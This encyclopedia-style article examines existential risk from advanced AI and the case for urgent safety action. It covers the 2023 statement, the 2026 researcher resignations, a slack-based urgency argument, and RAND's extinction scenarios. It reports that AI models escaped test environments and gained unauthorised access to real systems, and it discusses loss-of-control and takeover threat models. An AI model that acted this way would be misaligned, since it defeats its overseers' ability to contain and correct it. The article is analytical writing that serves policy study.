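# Existential risk from advanced AI as a reason for urgent action on safety and governance since 2023

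## The warnings of 2023 and the terms they used

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than today's will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The idea predates current AI systems. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts that in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the long-term effect of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it at all.

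Before 2023, existential risk from AI was mainly a subject for philosophers and a small number of computer scientists. Since then it has been a question of public policy. Many AI researchers, company heads and legislators now argue that AI models are improving so fast that work on their safety, and on the rules for building them, is urgent. Their opponents reply that the danger is remote or unproven, that the warnings benefit the companies whose staff issue them, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

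### Models, compute, alignment and governance

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each prediction to improve the next one. Later phases use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. Programmers do not write the resulting skills by hand, and developers can so far explain only a small part of what the parameters do. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser and works through many steps without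 a person directing each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while training a model. Engineers usually estimate a language model's pretraining compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute matters to the debate because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it, and because outsiders can count chips and data centres more easily than ideas.

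Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is its absence. Brookings retells a small example from a computer racing game. The developers trained an agent to collect as many points as possible, assuming this would make it win the race, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points and did not win. Such a gap between the score and the intention is harmless in a game. The worry is that in more capable systems it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the systems they have built.

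AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements people use to decide who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. It would still be needed if alignment improved, because a system that does exactly what its user intends can help that user carry out a massacre.

Two other terms appear in nearly every warning. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, a usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion, means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research, and so on.

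### Existential and catastrophic risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* supplied the standard definition of existential risk. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction is the clearest case under both definitions, but if a regime or a set of machines took permanent control of the world and left people with no say over their future, that would also count, even if nobody died.

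Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It covers the possibility of very large harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Russell, a prominent voice on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, described two cases to the news agency AFP that illustrate the difference (Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*). He thinks that over the next year or two the greater danger is human misuse, such as a terrorist attack with the help of AI. If such an attack released a pathogen that killed a hundred million people, it would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. His other case is an AI system outside human control that makes and spreads new pathogens because people stand in the way of its goals. If nobody survived, the catastrophe would be existential.

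The distinction matters because a good deal of evidence about AI bears on very large disasters, and much less bears on extinction. Speakers who treat the two as interchangeable can make extinction appear better supported than it is. Critics also often make the reverse mistake of assuming that if extinction is speculative, a very large disaster must be too.

### The statement of 30 May 2023

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". According to its preamble, which is longer than the statement itself, the statement was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of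 how many experts shared that concern. Common knowledge here means that each worried expert would know about the others, and would know that the others knew too.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of the three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist of OpenAI; professors from Chinese universities; and a former president of Estonia.

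The press release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, did not sign either, and his reasons were partly about timing. In 2024 he said that general intelligence in machines would take years, maybe decades, and that people had underestimated the difficulty throughout the history of AI.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 gives no probability, date or policy, which made a broad coalition possible. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in three, and chief executives who wanted to keep building AI could join professors who wanted them to stop. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence of how large or how near the danger is, though they are good evidence that concern about extinction was respectable among leading researchers in 2023. The headline of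 the press release went further than the statement, describing the risk of extinction as "on scale with nuclear war". The signatories had endorsed a claim about priorities, which is compatible with a smaller risk that gets too little attention.

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center, gave some of the argument that the statement lacked. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch the world off guard. He also said that societies had to address the harms AI was already causing. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a suspicion that has followed such warnings ever since.

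### Attention lost and regained, 2023 to 2026

The statement came two months after an open letter in which Elon Musk and many others asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments, and a few weeks after Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. Hinton said he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work together, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

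By then governments were turning to other things. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the successor to the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A Brookings commentary that July approved of the change. It conceded that existential risk would one day need an answer but argued that there was plenty of time, because progress seemed to be slowing. It cited a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That last claim has held up least well, since fourteen months later Amodei wrote that progress had sped up sharply, partly because AI systems were helping to build their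 successors.

The theme returned in 2026, when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February with a warning that the world was in peril. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping development.

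### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. His posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* prints nearly in full, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they said so more frankly in private than to the press. By his account, many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but thought they had to build superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly. He saw hope in agreements between American companies, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

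Several of Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that the company would cut corners as the race tightened. In a CNN interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. His warning combined a forecast about future systems with a report of what his colleagues believed.

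Coxon's colleagues could confirm or deny the second part, and within a day three of them had publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, replied in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned, and that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals were less responsible. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) has the fullest version of his reply. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called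 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is correct or even typical. All three men do safety research, a job that attracts people who already worry, and Marks offered no survey to support his remark about seniority. The dates also differ more than the coverage suggested, since Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific", though he too wanted governments to regulate.

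Other critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this view but did not share it. Coxon could answer that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, as he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but Hubinger and Marks still worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, publicly admitting that one's employer has no plan for its central technical problem seems unlikely to attract investors.

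Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and roughly one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, as American opinion had turned against data centres that spring, and warns that a claim can seem more plausible just because people see it repeatedly. True and false warnings can spread in the same way, so the audience figures are not evidence of who is right.

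The warnings had political effects. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei then published an essay in favour of pacing, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. President Donald Trump rejected new controls and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The New Indian Express.

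The warnings continued into the autumn and gave nearer dates. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, had backed Coxon in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November Christiano sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was lecturing in Toronto on the possibility of AI systems taking over from humans. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reported that Hinton, who had organised the lectures, said that on Christiano's account this could happen within 18 months, and that he would pass the message on to a group of government leaders that Friday.

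## What makes a risk urgent: the argument in five premises

A risk is important if a great deal would be lost, and urgent if little time remains to prevent the loss. Suppose astronomers find two asteroids, each large enough to wipe out humanity. One will strike in a hundred years and the other in three, and a mission to deflect either would take about three years to build and fly. The two risks are equally important, but governments would have to start work on the near asteroid immediately, while they could spend decades improving telescopes and rockets before committing to a design for the distant one.

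The one-sentence statement of May 2023 included no date, so it was a claim about importance. Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano did give dates in their 2026 warnings, but urgency also depends on how long safeguards take to put in place, and three years is plenty of time for one that takes a month.

### Slack

Let T be the time until AI systems have some dangerous capability, and let L be the lead time of a safeguard, meaning the time between deciding on it and having it in force. The slack is the difference:

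slack = T − L

A risk is urgent with respect to a safeguard when the slack is near or below zero, so the same risk can be urgent for one safeguard and not for another. A company that has kept a working off switch can shut a model down in minutes, whereas a legislature may need years to require such switches. If the slack is far below zero, the safeguard will come too late even if work on it starts today, and people need a faster safeguard or a way to delay the danger.

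Policy takes a long time to make. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He adds that the first policy steps were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has an obvious interest in how Congress regulates his company, but his point about legislative speed does not depend on his forecast.

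For example, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House of Representatives had one week in mid-September 2026 to act before recessing until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the window before the elections "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

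The lead time also continues after a bill passes. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. That official could then license independent organisations, which would assess the companies only once they had their licences.

### A statute set against a forecast

For example, a statute's main duties might begin 18 months after passage, to give companies and regulators time to prepare. For T, we can use a date from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. On some tentative extrapolations, AI systems could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

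Counting from 1 January 2027, T is then 18 months. If the legislature needs p months to pass the statute, L is p + 18, and the slack in months is

18 − (p + 18) = −p

The duties begin on the forecast date only if the legislature passes the statute on New Year's Day. If passage takes a year, they begin in July 2029, a year after that date.

Automated research is only a proxy for danger in this calculation. A system might do months of research and remain under full control, while a less capable one might help someone make a weapon. The milestone is relevant because AI systems that do research could speed up later developments. A statute in force is likewise only a proxy for a safeguard that works.

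Forecasters also revise their dates, and a case for legislation that depends on one date has to be rebuilt each time they do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). If that date were right, even a statute passed on 1 January 2027 would come into force at least six months late.

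A better guide is the probability that the slack is negative, P(T < L), taken over all the dates considered possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster's median date for the dangerous capability is five years away, with a 20 per cent chance that it arrives within 18 months and a further 15 per cent chance that it arrives in the following year. If the statute takes a year to pass, its lead time is 30 months. The median forecast then leaves 30 months to spare, but there is still a 35 per cent chance that the capability arrives first. Passing the statute immediately would reduce this to 20 per cent.

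A person who thinks the danger is probably years away can therefore call a statute urgent without contradiction. By the same numbers, a statute passed immediately would be in time in four cases out of five. The lead time is also uncertain, and someone unsure whether Congress will need one year or four should account for both possibilities.

### The five premises

The argument for urgent action on existential risk from AI runs as follows:

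1. Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Systems able to do so may arrive within years.
3. Present methods would not reliably keep such systems under control.
4. The probability of the catastrophe and the size of the loss together justify costly action.
5. Acting now achieves more than acting later.

The claims about catastrophe, arrival and control together imply that humanity may face an existential risk within years unless somebody finds better methods. Concluding that anyone should pay to reduce that risk also requires the premise about cost, and even then a government might reasonably plan to pay in 2035. The comparison between acting now and acting later makes the conclusion urgent. Slack matters to this comparison because delay raises the probability that a safeguard comes too late. But delay can also improve a safeguard, since people learn while they wait, so the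 comparison could in principle go either way.

Accepting all five premises does not settle which measure to adopt. WLRN reported that the bill Senator Sanders planned with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Amodei had proposed a much milder measure, mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with a government power to block their release. Supporters of either could accept every premise, but they must also show things that evidence of AI's potential to cause extinction does not help to show. Those who want testing must show that the tests would detect the danger, and those who want a ban must show that governments could enforce it and that it would be worth the lost benefits.

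People who reject one of the premises may still have reason to act. Even if dangerous systems are decades away, work may need to start now on safeguards that take decades to develop. Malicious users remain a problem even if developers can control their systems. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon even if AI never replaced much human labour. That possibility would support action against a catastrophic risk, though perhaps not an existential one.

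People who disagree about the argument seem to disagree mostly about the premises on arrival and control. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including premises the speakers left unstated. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They found a real contradiction in 82 per cent of the pairs, and traced the differences mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

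Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and two human coders checked the extracted reasoning for only thirty speakers. Still, the finding is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change a moral conviction.

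### Published versions of the argument

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), matches the five premises most closely. It was published in *Science* in May 2024. They ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains within the current decade or the next. To explain why such AI could be hard to control, they argue that the reward signal in training captures developers' intentions only in part, and that training data never covers every situation a system will meet. An autonomous system could therefore pursue unintended goals. If it could also gain money, influence and access to other computers, people might be unable to stop it, and humanity could go extinct.

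They argue that society should act now because it is already behind schedule and because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They don't estimate how bad either would be. The claim is plausible for research and monitoring, which are cheap compared with the losses at issue. It is much less obvious for a halt to AI development, which could delay the medical advances they also expect from AI.

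Because the dates are uncertain, Bengio and his co-authors propose rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow, so that legislators who disagree about timing can vote for the same law. Most of the time needed to put the rules in place then passes before the milestone. The time from the milestone to effective enforcement still has to be shorter than the time from the milestone to the danger.

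Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar idea. It argues that any path to extinction by a rogue AI has checkpoints that would show when the hypothetical risk was becoming pressing enough to prioritize. But a checkpoint helps only if people can respond before the danger arrives. If the response is a statute that takes 30 months to pass and come into force, the checkpoint has to come 30 months before the danger. People also have to notice the checkpoint, and Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

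A much leaner argument appears in Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021). Flint divides it into four cases:

- **Attention:** Every powerful system so far, from the courts to Google's search engine, has needed people to run it, and AI may soon produce powerful systems that do not.
- **Concern:** Engineers could improve every part of such systems by trial and error, so the people who deploy them would gain power within years or decades. Quick gains in human power have historically raised existential risk.
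- **Intervention:** Companies deploy AI at the rate that economic incentives dictate, which suggests that nobody is coordinating on a safer one.
- **Action:** To claim that nothing would help, one would have to rule out every possible measure.

Flint does not need the premise that AI systems will escape control, because people who control them could also do terrible damage. Later events also support his observation about incentives. When Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed a slower pace in September 2026, they in effect agreed that the market had been setting the pace. But "years or decades" is too vague to establish urgency. And even if a measure would help, its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits, or it might work at least as well in ten years.

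*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deliberately sets a low bar for timing by counting a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive as a credible near-term risk. The post concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. Like the five premises, it does not specify what form those measures should take, which a footnote leaves to further discussion.

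One commenter, fergusq, objected that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 per cent, because language models lack abilities that general intelligence would require. Another calculated that a 25 per cent chance over the next century, spread evenly, gives 2.5 per cent per decade, and that even a fifth of that, 0.5 per cent, would be worth worrying about. It is easy to arrive near 1 per cent this way, but the result depends on the 25 per cent, which the commenter conceded might be far too high.

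fergusq raised an objection that is harder to answer and applies even if the 1 per cent figure is right. The commenter argued that researchers cannot study a technology that does not exist, and that many well-funded people are already trying. This challenges the premise that acting now achieves more. The objection has lost some force since OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken out of test environments, because researchers can now examine at least some failures of control in real systems. What they learn may not apply to superintelligence.

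80,000 Hours also makes five claims, but they differ from the five premises above. It argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, that this could transform society, that the transformation could be very fast, that it would bring existential risks among other challenges, and that work on those challenges is tractable but neglected. It concludes that AI poses the most pressing problems facing humanity. By its estimate, only a few thousand people work on the main challenges. That neglect is a good reason for an individual to choose a career in the field, but it matters less to a legislature, which has to judge whether a particular law would work.

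A different notion of urgency appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report whose contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent staff as well as academics in China and Europe. It assesses urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast the harm spreads and how long the window for intervention stays open. It assesses consequences by reach, duration and reversibility. Crossing the two yields four types of situation, without numerical thresholds:

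| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Localised | Rapid response to contain the harm |
| Lower, with a long window for intervention | Widespread and gradual | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management |

The window for intervention is close to the idea of slack, but present harm is not. An AI system that permanently escaped human control would be a new kind of event, so a measure that gives weight to harm already occurring will tend to rate it as less urgent than fraud, however short the window. The report accordingly names misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing current concerns, and leaves existential risk to forward-looking assessment. It partly corrects for this by calling for particular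 emphasis on safeguards before deployment wherever advances could lead towards superintelligence. Present harm is a poor guide to the urgency of a disaster that happens once, though it is sensible for an official with a limited budget to count it.

### Research, rule-making and slowing down

Because slack depends on the safeguard, the urgency of research, of rule-making and of slowing down are separate questions.

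Research on alignment and control has the least predictable lead time. Bengio and colleagues write that it may require breakthroughs, and that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Funding cannot guarantee breakthroughs by a given date, so the research can be urgent even for someone who does not expect dangerous systems for twenty years. Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

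Researchers also need time to check one another's results. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample was too small to establish a rate, and only one person coded the papers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8 per cent. But if outside checks are rare, a promising method will often still need independent testing after publication before developers can rely on it as a safeguard.

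Rule-making has a more predictable lead time, but rules can also come too early. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests, but not yet for the stricter controls that might suit something as dangerous as weapons-grade nuclear material. Legislators can shorten the remaining lead time without settling every detail, for instance by setting up and staffing an agency before its main duties begin.

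Slowing down acts on the other side of the subtraction. Research and rules help only if they arrive before the danger, whereas a slowdown of d months postpones the danger itself:

slack = (T + d) − L

In the example of the statute that takes a year to pass, a twelve-month slowdown would raise the slack from minus twelve months to zero, provided that legislators did not treat the extra year as a reason to wait. The slowdown would immediately begin to delay benefits and give an advantage to rivals who do not slow down. The case for slowing down now therefore depends on whether research and rules would otherwise be late and whether people would use the extra time.

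Deciding to prepare for a slowdown is separate from deciding to slow down, and the preparation takes time. A government cannot halt a training run it does not know about, or enforce a halt without legal authority and inspectors. Bengio and colleagues want governments to build this capacity now but use it only in response to worrying capabilities. A person can accept this proposal and still think a halt today would be premature.

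## The range of outcomes, from large disasters to extinction

An existential catastrophe caused by advanced AI could take very different forms, including futures in which everybody dies and futures in which most people live in comfort. It helps to separate the outcome for humanity from its cause, because one cause can have many outcomes. A war, for example, might end in a disaster from which the survivors recover, or leave one government in charge of the planet for good.

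### End states and hard cases

| End state | What becomes of people | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Very many die or lose their livelihoods, but the survivors rebuild | No |
| Collapse without recovery | Some survive but never rebuild an advanced civilisation | Yes |
| Lasting tyranny | A small group rules everyone else, and nobody can remove it | Only if it is permanent |
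| Permanent disempowerment | People live well or badly, but no longer have any say in humanity's future | Yes on the usual definitions, though some people disagree |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | Yes |

If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people would die, around ten times as many as in the Second World War. But more than seven billion would survive, with their farms, factories and libraries intact, and they would very probably recover unless the pandemic set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

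A stable world dictatorship is harder to classify. Past dictatorships ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. A world government would face no foreign powers, and with capable enough AI it might not need a human army. It would meet both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions if it never fell, but if it fell after two hundred years, people could start again despite having suffered enormously. Calling a dictatorship existential therefore always involves a forecast, since even after fifty years nobody living under it could tell whether it would ever fall.

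The most disputed case is a comfortable population with no say in its future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe something close to it as relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. They consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall below today's, because humanity could no longer choose what to use its resources for. Someone who judges a future only by how well people live could reasonably disagree, and might even prefer it to a present in which many people are poor. But comfort is not very secure if it depends on systems that nobody can influence. A population that leaves decisions to machines still has a say in its future if it can take those decisions back whenever it likes.

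The definitions also differ on whose future counts. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out that Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth, whereas hers follows Ord's in referring to humanity. If machines replaced people and flourished, it would be much easier to argue under Bostrom's definition than under Ord's that no existential catastrophe had occurred.

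These disagreements affect the probabilities people quote. A forecaster who counts comfortable disempowerment will report a higher probability of existential catastrophe than one who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future.

### Routes to catastrophe

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths, in which people either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. But catastrophe could also come from a concentration of power, a war between states, or the gradual displacement of people from economic and political decisions, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted.

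Concentration of power is the clearest example. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do much of this work, and could also help a government predict unrest and stop it early. The ruling group would need AI systems that reliably followed its wishes, so better alignment would not prevent this concentration of power and might make it easier.

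Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. They think a race between the United States and China to build it could start a war, partly because faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. That might tempt a government to let AI make decisions about nuclear launches. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. An AI system's capabilities are also much harder to measure than missiles are to count, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

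Fear of a future imbalance could be as dangerous as an actual imbalance. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence. Even so, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might strike while it still could. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, think AI probably won't cause a major war. Their commentary, as described in a RAND newsletter, identifies six ways it could and explains why they think it unlikely.

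Loss of control, the main concern in the warnings of 2026, could lead to almost any of the end states in the table. AI systems might kill people who stood in their way, or they might make the important decisions themselves and leave people alone.

### Biological and cyber misuse

Malicious use requires only a person who wants to do harm and a model that makes it easier. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much easier models make it for novices in biology, and their results at first seem to conflict.

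*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks that can be done at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy to more than 17 per cent, from about 5 per cent with ordinary internet access. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but it gives the confidence interval as an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy figures is roughly three and a half. Novices with models often came close to the experts' scores or beat them, though on a long-form virology test they did about as well as novices without models.

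The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), was a randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants, some of whom had access to language models from mid-2025. Those with access needed less time and fewer attempts to succeed at cell culture. But the researchers concluded that good results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments.

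The proposed explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. Keeping a sample sterile, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or not know what to ask next. Of the participants who had models, 40 per cent never uploaded an image for analysis.

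The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a beginner could do. Its results are reassuring about amateurs using the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old, and participants with more training in using them might have done better. The trial also did not measure how much a model would help a trained scientist or a government weapons programme, which already have the tacit knowledge that novices lack. Neither study shows much about extinction. Growing cells in a dish is far short of making a pathogen that spreads around the world, and RAND's researchers found that even such a pathogen might not kill everyone.

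In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which is evidence from outside the laboratory that models can carry out at least some cyberattacks. It does not show that they could cause a disaster, because an intrusion can kill people only through something physical, such as a power grid, a hospital or a weapon. A long blackout across several countries is a catastrophic risk because it could cause many deaths, but an attacker would have to do much more to cause extinction.

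### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND examined what it would take for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, however severe. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

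They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of them, some people would probably survive. Humans are too numerous and too widely spread, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. This finding applies to present arsenals. In The Debrief, the panellist Geist agreed that extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", but thought a country could probably build such an arsenal if it really wanted to.

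Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but an AI system would also have to reach the isolated communities that remained. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

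The scenario of deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, but industry can make gases that have a far stronger warming effect and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Someone would have to run a very large chemical industry and keep its purpose secret.

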